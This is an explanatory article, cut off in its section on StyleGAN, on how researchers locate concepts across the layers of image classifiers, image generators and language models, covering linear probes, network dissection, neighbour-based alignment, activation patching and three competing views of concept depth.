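# Where Concepts Are Found Inside Classifiers, Image Generators and Language Models

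## What it means for a concept to sit at a layer

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The transformations are learned in training, which adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs are right, and the resulting activations have no labels. Still, researchers can often predict from activations alone whether a photograph contains a tree or whether a film review is favourable. Properties like these, which people can name and label in data, are called concepts.

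How easily researchers can read a concept from a network depends heavily on which layer they examine. A concept may be nearly undetectable at the start, easy to read halfway through, and harder to read again by the end. Nobody has settled whether a general rule predicts where a concept will be clearest across image classifiers, image generators and language models.

Anyone who builds a monitor, a detector that reads a model's activations during use and raises an alarm when a worrying concept appears, has to choose which layer to read. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations or weights faces the same choice. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners routinely read text models at the final layer. Across its 383 test configurations, the best layer beat the final one by 3 percentage points on average. *Model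 Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the two usual alternatives. One is to assume that the middle layers are the most informative, which takes no extra work but ignores what the concept is. The other is to train a separate detector at every layer, and often at every position in the text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is a long chain of reasoning. A reliable rule for choosing the layer would make most of that work unnecessary.

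### How four kinds of network turn input into output

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier called VGG-16. It begins with 13 convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the image. Each filter, or unit, produces a map of where in the image it responds. Over these layers, the maps shrink from 224×224 positions to 14×14, while the number of maps per layer grows to 512. Three further layers combine the final maps into a probability for each of 365 kinds of scene.

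The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) works in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning numbers into an image. During training, it competes with a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. The generator that Bau and colleagues studied was trained without human labels. It starts from 512 random numbers, turns them into 512 maps of 4×4 positions, and raises the resolution in stages over 15 convolutional layers to produce a 256×256 image.

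A diffusion model also makes images out of noise, but it sends the image through the same network many times. In training, engineers mix random noise into real images and have the network predict that noise, or equivalently the clean image. To generate a picture, they start from pure noise and remove a little on each pass. The network also receives the noise level, which is the amount of noise in the current image. The classic network is the U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image step by step to a small grid, the bottleneck processes that grid, and the decoder enlarges it back to full size. Skip connections copy the encoder's outputs to the decoder stages of the same resolution. Many newer diffusion models use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Because each layer runs at many noise levels, the location of a concept in a diffusion model includes both a layer and a noise level.

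An autoregressive transformer, the design behind most chatbots, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from those before it. It represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each operation adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, mapping x to x + r(x). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives the same form for the layers of ResNet image classifiers. In a transformer, the running sum is called the residual stream, and whatever an early layer adds to it stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and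 turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Four things "located" can mean

Someone who claims that "tree" sits at layer 5 might mean that the layer contains information about trees, that a simple detector can decode that information, that single units match the concept, or that the network uses the information. People often move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one may not support the next.

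The weakest claim is that a concept is present at a layer, and it holds so widely that it tells us very little. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes this point for generators. The generator's later layers work only from the current layer's output, so if the finished picture shows a tree, that output already contains everything needed to draw one. We therefore know without an experiment that the information is there, and the open question is how the layer encodes it.

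Language models are similar. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts produce different activations with probability one in standard transformers with random starting weights, and that this remains true after ordinary training. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations at a single layer. So any property determined by a prompt's wording, such as whether it contains a negation, is present at every layer of such a model.

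The argument that a generator's layer must contain everything that ends up in the picture holds only if every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a U-Net, the skip connections go around the bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone need not contain everything.

A concept is linearly decodable at a layer if a weighted sum of the activations predicts it well above chance. A concept can be present at a layer without being linearly decodable there. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear decodability has a definite meaning only if it names the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. Their best illustration is an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear detectors told white stones from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When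 the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", with the same network and games, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%. If the researchers had tried only the first labels, they might well have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

A concept can sit at a layer without any single unit responding to it. A weighted sum that detects trees can draw on hundreds of units, none of which would look like a tree detector on inspection. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trace how vision research moved from tying each filter to one concept towards treating a concept as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many filters. They consider standard image networks too entangled for filters and concepts to match one-to-one.

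A model uses a concept at a layer if altering the activations that encode the concept changes the output accordingly. Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms, between the input and the layer, from how it is used, between the layer and the output, and a detector tests only the path up to the layer.

### Why a concept gets easier to read when nothing has been added

Detectors often do better at later layers, even though a later layer gets all its information from earlier ones. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the concept, Y an early layer and Z a later one, then depth can only preserve or lose information about the concept.

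Alain and Bengio still found that detectors improved with depth. In ResNet-50, which classifies images into the thousand categories of the ImageNet photo collection, a linear detector misclassified 99% of images from raw pixels, 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the sixteenth. They attribute this to the network rearranging information into a more convenient form. They give the example of a photograph of a lion stored as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the photograph, but a person facing the lion could not read it fast enough to react.

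A concept can become linearly detectable at a layer that adds no new information. Suppose a layer outputs a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the concept is "a and b have the same sign". No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold gets more than three of the four cases right. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear detector gets all four right, because the product is +1 exactly when the signs agree. Some information has been lost, since a cannot be recovered from ab.

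*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) generalizes this idea as V-information, which measures how much an input helps a predictor drawn from a limited family V, such as all linear detectors. Intercepted encrypted messages contain the enemy's plans in the classical sense, but a reader who cannot break the cipher cannot use them, so decrypting the messages creates usable information. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, because transforming the input only makes existing information more usable.

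Similarly, when a detector's score falls towards the end of a network, the score alone does not show whether the information is gone or has changed into a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

### Linear probes and the depth at which they succeed

The detector is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio write the probe at layer k as softmax(W·h + b), where h is the vector of activations and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Researchers fit the weights W and b on labelled examples, then test the probe on examples it has not seen. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, because they take readings without affecting how it runs.

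A good probe score may not reflect anything the network has learned. In the same paper, probes on an untrained small digit classifier improved from 8% error on the input to 2% after a few layers of random weights, so an untrained copy makes a useful baseline. The result can also depend on the size of the probe and on the readout, which is how activations at many positions are reduced to the probe's input, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, classes decodability as fairly coarse, correlational evidence even when everything goes well.

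Probing every layer gives one score per layer, and researchers then have to turn those scores into a location. For example, the probes for a concept in a 12-layer network might score, from the first layer to the last, 55, 62, 74, 85, 90, 91, 92, 92, 91, 90, 88 and 84% accuracy. The peak depth is the layer with the best score. Here layers 7 and 8 tie at 92, and the convention is to take the earlier one. The onset depth is the first layer whose score reaches a chosen fraction of the best score. With a threshold of 95%, a layer must reach 0.95 × 92 = 87.4. Layer 4 scores 85 and layer 5 scores 90, so the onset is at layer 5. A threshold of 90% would move it to layer 4, and one of 99% would move it to layer 7.

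Published studies use other rules as well. Batra and colleagues count a layer as near-best if it scores within 0.01 of the top. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, who probed nine language models, define a "jumping point", the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and a "converging point", the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. On the same twelve scores these rules disagree widely:

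| Rule | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping point (Jin and colleagues) | 2 | 17% |
| Onset, at 95% of the best score | 5 | 42% |
| First near-best layer (Batra and colleagues) | 6 | 50% |
| Peak | 7 | 58% |
| Converging point (Jin and colleagues) | 11 | 92% |

One paper could report that a concept "emerges" 17% of the way through the network, and another could report 92% from the same data. The final layer, the usual choice, scores 84, 8 points below the peak.

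Relative depth, shown in the right-hand column, is a layer's position as a share of all layers, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. It lets us compare networks with different numbers of layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 20 of 40 are both at 50%. Small differences in convention can change it. For example, Jin and colleagues number layers from zero, which would lower both of their entries in the table by about 8 percentage points.

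Comparing depths across different kinds of network requires more caution. A classifier takes in pixels at 0% depth and a GAN generator outputs them at 100%, so a "late" layer is far from the image in a classifier but close to it in a generator. In a U-Net, the bottleneck is near 50%, and a layer at 80% works at a similar resolution to one at 20%.

### Matching single units to concepts

Network dissection tests whether a single unit matches a concept. It compares the places in an image where the unit is active with the places where the concept appears. A separate segmentation network, which labels every pixel, supplies the concept's region. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

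IoU = (pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present) ÷ (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 200, and 60 pixels belong to both. The union is 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/240 = 0.25. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In practice, researchers add up the intersection and union counts over a large set of images, then label each unit with its highest-scoring concept.

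A unit with a low IoU can still be informative about a concept. Bau and colleagues treat a unit as active only where its response is in the top 1% of all its responses. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels in the dataset, even a unit that is active only on those pixels can score at most 0.1. This helps explain why their summaries include units that score as low as 0.04. One unit in their classifier matches airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a simple threshold on its response separates airplane photographs from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a dataset the network had not trained on.

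The scores are not comparable across studies, though. In 2018 Bau and colleagues chose the most informative threshold separately for each unit and concept, and found a table unit with an IoU of 0.34, which does not mean it is nearly four times as good as the airplane unit. The segmentation network's mistakes also affect the test, which can only find concepts on that network's list.

### Comparing two models by their neighbours

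Unlike probes and dissection, nearest-neighbour alignment doesn't need labelled concepts. It compares two models by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model's representation are also close together in the other's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to argue that networks trained on different data are converging on a shared representation of the world.

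The procedure starts with a set of n items, such as captioned photographs, which go through both models (the photographs through an image model, say, and the captions through a language model). For each item i, researchers find the k other items whose activations are most similar in model A, and do the same in model B. The item's score is the share of neighbours in common:

s(i) = |neighbours in A ∩ neighbours in B| ÷ k

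The alignment of the two models is the average of s(i) over all items. A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no item shares any neighbours between them. Unrelated models would score about k/n by chance. Researchers can compute the score for any pair of layers, such as the layers a third of the way into each model. A high score does not show which concepts the two layers share.

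The alignment score depends heavily on the number of items available as neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared an image model with a language model and got a score of 0.135 for k = 10 on 1,024 items. With 15 million items, the score dropped to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that the models shared less than one neighbour in a hundred. When items are sparse, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, and the models agree. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose in the image model and a caption about the same make in the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that such models share broad categories but differ in finer structure. An alignment score should therefore be reported with k and the number of items, just as an onset should be reported with its threshold.

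A related method matches single units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) correlates the activation maps of units in GANs and other image networks over 1,600 generated pictures, and keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. It typically finds about 50 shared concepts, including some for contours and colours. Matched units may come from different layers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies much the same matching to image and text transformers.

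### Testing for use by intervention

To find out whether a network uses a concept at some layer, researchers have to change the activations there, which is called an intervention, and watch the output. The simplest interventions in a generator are ablation, which forces a set of units to zero, and insertion, which forces them to a high value. Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect of units on a concept as the average amount of the concept in pictures with the units forced on, minus the average amount with the units forced off. To measure the amount of tree in a picture, for example, the segmentation network counts the tree pixels.

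A weak effect does not prove that the concept plays no part. Bau and colleagues found a unit in a kitchen generator that responds to windows, but the generator often drew large windows when that unit was inactive. Presumably, other units can also produce windows.

Activation patching is a finer-grained method. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activations at one place from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the output moves towards that of the run they copied from, the activations at that place affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used this method on a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes, and also trained linear probes for the count. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and computes its output from one extra vector, the class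 token.

The two methods gave conflicting results. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from a patch that contained a shape. But copying such a patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although the patch showed the same shape in both images. In the final layers, probes on those patches were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches did not change the answer. The class token gave accurate probe readings from the middle layers on but affected the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting the count from the patches in the middle layers and has finished by the end. The experiment used a toy task and a single trained network, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

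Larger models show the same kind of gap. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, so its accuracy gave no reason to prefer one layer to another. Interventions on one layer at a time, however, had their largest effect at layer 5. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a thing and its broader category were linearly decodable in all four language models it tested. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but pushing activations along the decoded directions only weakly affected which word the model predicted.

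## Three views on whether there is a general rule

Researchers have given three broad answers to what determines a concept's depth in a network. On the training-objective view, where concepts are clearest depends on what the network has to output. On the common-order view, simple concepts appear before abstract ones, at similar relative depths in every model. On the distributed view, a concept extends over several layers in a way that differs from model to model, so no rule could assign it to a single layer. Few researchers defend any of these views in a pure form, and some hold parts of two.

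### The training-objective view

The argument has four steps:

1. Training changes a network's weights only to reduce errors in the output. The last layers therefore carry what the output needs, in the form it needs.
2. A classifier outputs a label, which is a concept or something close to one.
3. An image generator outputs pixels, and a language model outputs a score for each possible next token, so their last layers have to turn concepts back into detail.
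4. Concepts are therefore clearest at the end of a classifier, and earlier than that in a generator or a language model.

The second step is strongly supported for the labels themselves. A classifier's last operation computes each label's score as a weighted sum of activations, just as a linear probe does, so if the classifier is accurate, its labels have to be linearly decodable just before the output. The step is less certain for other concepts. Recognizing beds helps a scene classifier tell bedrooms from kitchens, so "bed" should be easy to decode near the end of the network, but a concept that no label depends on might become harder to decode in later layers.

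The third step has a gap. Even though a generator has to turn "tree" into bark-coloured pixels, "tree" need not get harder to read, because in a transformer the residual stream can carry the concept all the way to the end. The view needs a further reason for a decline, for instance that detail crowds out the concept. It also has to account for prompts that ask about the concept. Jin and colleagues end each film review with an instruction to judge whether it is positive or negative. The next token should then name the sentiment, so on this view the sentiment should stay readable up to the last layer.

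Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) write in *Layer by Layer* that the last layer of a language model can become "overly specialized to the pretraining objective". Their main, narrower claim is that autoregressive training in particular produces the peak at mid-depth. They suggest that a network that predicts a sequence strictly in order compresses non-local details in its middle layers and later expands the relevant ones again. Compression here means that the activations vary along relatively few directions. Layers near this bottleneck have dropped much of the noise but kept the useful context, which makes them good places to probe.

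Their own results only partly fit the narrow claim. Middle layers also do better than the last one in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, yet BERT shows little of the compression. So autoregression may explain the compression without explaining why middle layers do better. The broad view fits BERT, since BERT outputs tokens. But it does not easily explain image transformers that learn to reconstruct hidden patches, because Skean and colleagues found that probes on these models improve all the way to the last layer.

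Another version of the view is that the depth of a network's concepts depends on how much it predicts at once. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compares autoregressive language models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole passage from a corrupted copy. The hypothesis is that restoring everything together encourages a network to form global abstractions early. Models trained this way from the start did have a lot of redundancy in their early layers. Both kinds of model output tokens, so the type of output cannot fully explain any difference in the depth of their concepts.

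### The common-order view

A layer can only use what earlier layers pass to it. A network presumably has to work out what the words in a headline mean before it can detect sarcasm, so word meaning should be readable at an earlier layer than sarcasm. Two models trained on similar data have the same dependencies between concepts, so they should compute those concepts in the same order. If both also use a similar share of their layers for each step, each concept will appear at a similar relative depth.

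The last of these steps is the weakest. A model with more layers than it needs could finish computing the simple concepts in the first tenth of its layers, while another model could need half of its layers to do so. The concepts would then appear in the same order in both models but at different depths.

In Jin and colleagues' version of the rule, which they call "concept depth", language models fully acquire more difficult concepts only at deeper layers. They report this pattern for tasks on facts, emotions and reasoning in three model families. However, they class tasks as easy partly because probes do well on them at shallow or middle layers, so the finding that easy tasks are readable early is partly true by definition. Their independent measure of difficulty, the average accuracy of three chat models that answered the questions directly, does not closely match this classification. The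 chat models got only 65% on common-knowledge claims and 66% on sarcastic headlines, both classed as easy, but 70% and 71% on two of the three tasks classed as complex. Jin and colleagues also found that models of similar size from different families can level off at different depths, which is stronger evidence against a shared relative depth than against a shared order.

In image networks, the usual account is that early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to more abstract features. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026), a study that matches brain recordings to pictures, examined where attention falls in seven image transformers. Five followed a broadly similar progression. The other two, CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learn to match images with captions, diverged in the deeper layers. The training objective alone may not explain this difference, since the five similar models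 did not all share one.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides better evidence. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For every pair of layers from different models, they measured how closely each text's 10 nearest neighbours matched. Neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model, but layers at corresponding depths in different models tended to agree, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. They conclude that the models share one progression from layer to layer, "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture.

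The stretching can be considerable. In the main example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of a text's ten neighbours in common. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so these layers are 31% and 48% of the way through. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40, at 94% and 95%, had six neighbours in common, none of which were among Llama's neighbours at layer 10. This is stronger evidence that the models share a sequence than that corresponding layers sit at the same percentage of depth.

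It also doesn't show that the sequence runs from simple to abstract, because the method uses no labelled concepts. Many of the neighbours at the earlier pair of layers shared an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, but Wolfram and Schein found no shared feature at the later pair. And all 24 models predict the next token, so someone who holds the training-objective view would expect them to resemble one another.

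### The convergence hypothesis and its silence about depth

People often cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in support of a common order. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge on a shared representation of the world even when their training objectives differ, and give three reasons:

- A network that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from than one that has to solve a few.
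- If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- Deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and the bias grows with size, so large networks should settle on the same simple ones.

They also give a derivation for an idealized world, in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Suppose a network learns from images alone to distinguish pairs that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. If f(x) is the vector the network assigns to image x, the best solution makes the similarity of two images

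⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) P(y))] + c

where P(x, y) is the probability of the two occurring together, P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. Each image stands for one event, so these probabilities belong to the events as much as to the images. A second network that sees only the descriptions faces the same probabilities and arrives at the same similarities.

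Real images and texts don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. In their measurements, better language models aligned more closely with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

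None of this is a claim about depth. The derivation treats a network as a single function f, without layers. When Huh and colleagues compare image models with language models, they score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, because they don't know in advance where a match might occur. A match between layers at 30% and 90% depth would count as much as one between two layers at 50%. They come closest to addressing depth when they cite an older experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who joined the first layers of one image network to the remaining layers of another and found that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

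Keeping the highest score also creates a problem when the models differ in size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the best of many comparisons looks good even between unrelated models. If M is the number of layer pairs, chance alone can push the expected maximum up to

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, which raises the second term by about a quarter. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that they no longer correspond, recompute the maximum many times, and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. After the correction, the convergence reported by measures of overall structure largely disappears. Agreement about which items are neighbours survives.

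*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of their data, but doubts that this means they recover reality itself and warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. The shuffling test addresses part of the concern about spurious correlation, because chance alone cannot explain the agreement that remains after it. "Overwhelming" still seems too strong a word for the evidence that image and language models agree, given how far the score fell when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool of possible neighbours.

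### The distributed view

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, calls concept formation "a depth-extended process, not a single-layer event", because each transformer layer adds to the residual stream. If a probe reads a concept best at layer 15, layers 10 to 14 helped to build it, and layer 15 is where the process peaks. Henry reports an average of about 2.2 separate zones per concept in language models. When a concept has two peaks, the directions that encode it at each are quite different, so a single human label may cover two things that the network represents separately.

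Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. Henry's procedure divides the entire network into zones, so every concept extends over some depth regardless of the data. The number of zones is more informative.

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, takes a distributed view based on image generators. In a GAN, a single vector near the input determines the whole picture, whereas in a diffusion model the picture depends on the starting noise, the prompt, and layers that the network runs many times, with skip connections around the bottleneck. Schaerf swapped activations between images one layer at a time and reports that almost every diffusion model has layers for structure, content and surface detail, but that their locations differ entirely from model to model.

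Schaerf and Henry mean different things by "distributed". Schaerf means that the picture as a whole depends on many layers, though its content may depend on just one, while Henry means that even a single concept occupies several stretches of the network. Schaerf also presents the varying positions as a challenge to the Platonic hypothesis, but Huh and colleagues never claimed that matching representations occur at matching depths. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence against the common-order view than against their hypothesis.

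### What each view predicts

Jin and colleagues studied only language models, and Schaerf studied only image generators, so several predictions in the table extend a view to networks that its proponents did not study.

| | Training-objective view | Common-order view | Distributed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Concepts tied to the labels are clearest in the last layers | Colours and textures become readable first, then objects and scenes, at similar relative depths | Each concept has several peaks, placed differently in different classifiers |
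| GAN generator | Objects are clearest before the last layers, which carry colour and fine detail | Simple concepts again come first, although the network runs from numbers to pixels | Several layers contribute to each concept, even though one vector determines the image |
| Diffusion model | Objects are clearest before the last layers, at any noise level where they are readable | The order is the same in every diffusion model | Structure, content and surface detail depend on different layers, whose positions vary by model |
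| Autoregressive transformer | Most concepts peak before the last layers, unless the next token depends on them | Facts and sentiment become readable before multi-step reasoning, at similar relative depths | Concepts often have two or more peaks, and models differ in where these fall |
| Finding that would count against the view | Networks that differ only in what they output have their peaks at the same depth | Concepts often swap places between models measured in the same way | Most concepts have one narrow peak, at the same relative depth in many models, and changing other layers has no effect |

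The GAN row is the hardest test for the common-order view. A generator starts far from the pixels, so it would be odd for it to determine colours and textures before the content of the image. A defender could restrict the view to networks that interpret input data, but then it would no longer be a general rule. The distributed view, by contrast, is hard to refute, because it mostly predicts variation and almost any irregular result fits that.

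### Where the views agree and where they part

Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing onset with peak. Suppose negation becomes readable at 20% depth and sarcasm at 50% in every language model, and both fade after 80%. The onsets would then support a common order, and the fading would support the training-objective view. Henry combines all three views to some extent, predicting that concepts will keep their relative order across models and describing a shift in the last layers from abstract concepts to the vocabulary of the next token.

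The views disagree about whether a model's output determines the depth at which concepts are most concentrated. Comparing a classifier with a GAN cannot settle this, because they differ in architecture and direction of processing as well as output. A fair test would keep the architecture and data fixed and change only the objective. If the peak stayed at the same depth, that would be strong evidence against the training-objective view.

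They also disagree about whether the order is stable. Jin and colleagues report a consistent pattern across nine tasks, while Henry found no support for a common order with seven concepts and partial support with seventeen. Further tests would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on probe results, and enough concepts that a few outliers can't determine the result.

Whether a concept has one location depends partly on how small a bump counts as a peak. In one worked example, Henry found ten zones for seven concepts with a very low threshold, but only seven zones with a higher one, an average of one per concept. To establish that the small bumps matter, researchers would have to show that changing the activations there affects what the model does.

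Finally, some of the pattern may come from the measuring method. Batra and colleagues found that the best layer came early in 61.1% of runs when they averaged activations over all tokens, but late in 66.8% when they read only a special class token. The effect is clearest in text models trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, whose best layer is early with averaging and near the end with a class-token or last-token readout. The objective and weights are the same in both cases, so the readout accounts for the whole shift. Anyone who claims that concepts are found at different depths in classifiers and language models has to rule out such an effect, which is difficult when a convolutional classifier has no last token to read.

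## A classifier and a GAN measured by the same test

When one study finds objects in the late layers of a classifier and another finds them in the early layers of a generator, the difference may come from the networks or from the measurements. In 2020 Bau and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by applying network dissection to both kinds of network, using the same segmentation network, list of concepts and thresholds. The classifier was a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, and the generator was a Progressive GAN, which is trained on small images first and then on larger ones.

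The test compared the classifier's units with the photograph going in and the generator's units with the picture coming out, but was otherwise the same. A generator unit that is active where a lamp shade will appear is part of the computation that draws the lamp shade. It cannot be detecting the shade, because the picture does not exist yet.

### Where the matching units are

In the classifier, the last of the 13 convolutional layers matched the most kinds of object. It had units for 51 of them, although the training labels named only scenes. The number of kinds of object part peaked two layers earlier, by a small margin. In a generator trained on photographs of kitchens, layer 5 of 15 matched the widest range of objects and parts.

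| | Classifier, layer 11 | Classifier, layer 13 | Kitchen generator, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | Distinct concepts | Distinct concepts | Units |
| Objects | 28 | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Size of each map | 14×14 | 14×14 | 16×16 |
| Units in the layer | 512 | 512 | 512 |

The classifier's figures count concepts, while the generator's count units, and several units can match the same concept. The classifier's layer matches 51 kinds of object, which takes at least 51 units. The generator's layer has 19 object units, which can match at most 19 kinds, so the classifier's layer covers more kinds of object. The figures for parts can't be compared, because the generator's 41 part units might match 41 kinds of part or only a few. The classifier also learned from 365 kinds of scene, and the generator only from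 kitchens, which contain fewer kinds of object.

"Part" has an unusually broad meaning here. Bau and colleagues split the box around each object into top and bottom halves and into left and right halves, and counted each half as a part. With 335 object classes, these halves account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. A "part" unit in the kitchen generator may match the upper half of an oven rather than a distinct component.

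The peaks are far apart in relative depth. The GAN's peak is at layer 5 of 15, or 33%, while the classifier's is at layer 13 of 16, or 81%. The classifier's last three layers are fully connected. Network dissection cannot examine them because each of their units gives a single number for the whole image, with no map to compare with an object's outline. The number of object classes rose from 28 to 51 over the last two layers that the test could reach. We don't know whether it would have kept rising in the last three, so these counts alone don't show that objects are clearest at the very end of a classifier.

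### What else changes with depth

A layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. The generator has 512 units in each of its first six layers, and the number then halves at each new resolution until layer 14 has 32. Even if every unit in layer 14 matched an object or a part, the total would be about half of the 60 in layer 5. The narrower layers may therefore explain part of the decline after the peak. But width cannot explain the rise before the peak, or the rise in the classifier between layers 11 and 13, because all of those layers have 512 units.

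The resolution of the maps also matters. In the generator's first two layers, each map has 4×4 positions, so one position covers 64×64 pixels of the finished picture. Suppose a unit is active on exactly one position, and the only object there is a cup 12 pixels wide and 12 pixels high. The IoU is 144 ÷ 4,096, or 0.035, just under the 0.04 that a unit needed to count. An object of 32×32 pixels in the same position would score 0.25. Coarse maps can therefore hide small objects in the early layers, but large ones such as refrigerators should still show up. (This is only approximate, because the researchers enlarged the maps by interpolation before comparing them.)

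The two peaks fall on grids of almost the same size, 14×14 and 16×16. Grid size, rather than depth or training, could therefore be part of the reason single units match objects best at these layers. It can't be the whole reason, because the classifier's count nearly doubled over layers with identical grids. Still, comparing one pair of networks does little to separate the effect of depth from the effects of everything that changes with it.

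The list of concepts is also biased, because it contains objects, parts, 25 materials and 11 colours but no edges. A unit that responds to vertical edges therefore cannot get a correct label. This makes the test better for comparing the number of object units across layers than for identifying what an early layer contains.

The segmentation network was trained on real photographs and scored a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. In their 2018 study of generators, Bau and colleagues found that distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator seemed to cause segmentation errors. Some units got labels like "sky" and "ground", but these labels disappeared when the researchers excluded units associated with unrealistic pictures.

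They also compared the automatic labels with human judgement, using the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the people shown the image patches that activated the unit most strongly described them with the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. It missed the other 47, including a unit for the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which were not on the list of concepts. The labels are usually right, but the test misses nearly a quarter of the units that people can name. The check covered only one layer, so the share of missed units might be different at other depths.

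### From layout to colour

The living-room generator shows more fully how units change from layer to layer. In the first layer, Bau and colleagues found almost no units that matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, with the greatest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, units matched materials, edges and colours.

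Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, found a similar order with a method that does not rely on single units. They studied StyleGAN, a later generator that feeds a transformed copy of its input vector into every layer. A Progressive GAN feeds the vector only into the first layer. In StyleGAN, researchers can therefore change the vector at some layers, leave it alone at the others, and see what changes in the picture. The procedure had three steps:

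1. They generated 500,000 pictures and had image classifiers score each one for a property, such as indoor lighting.
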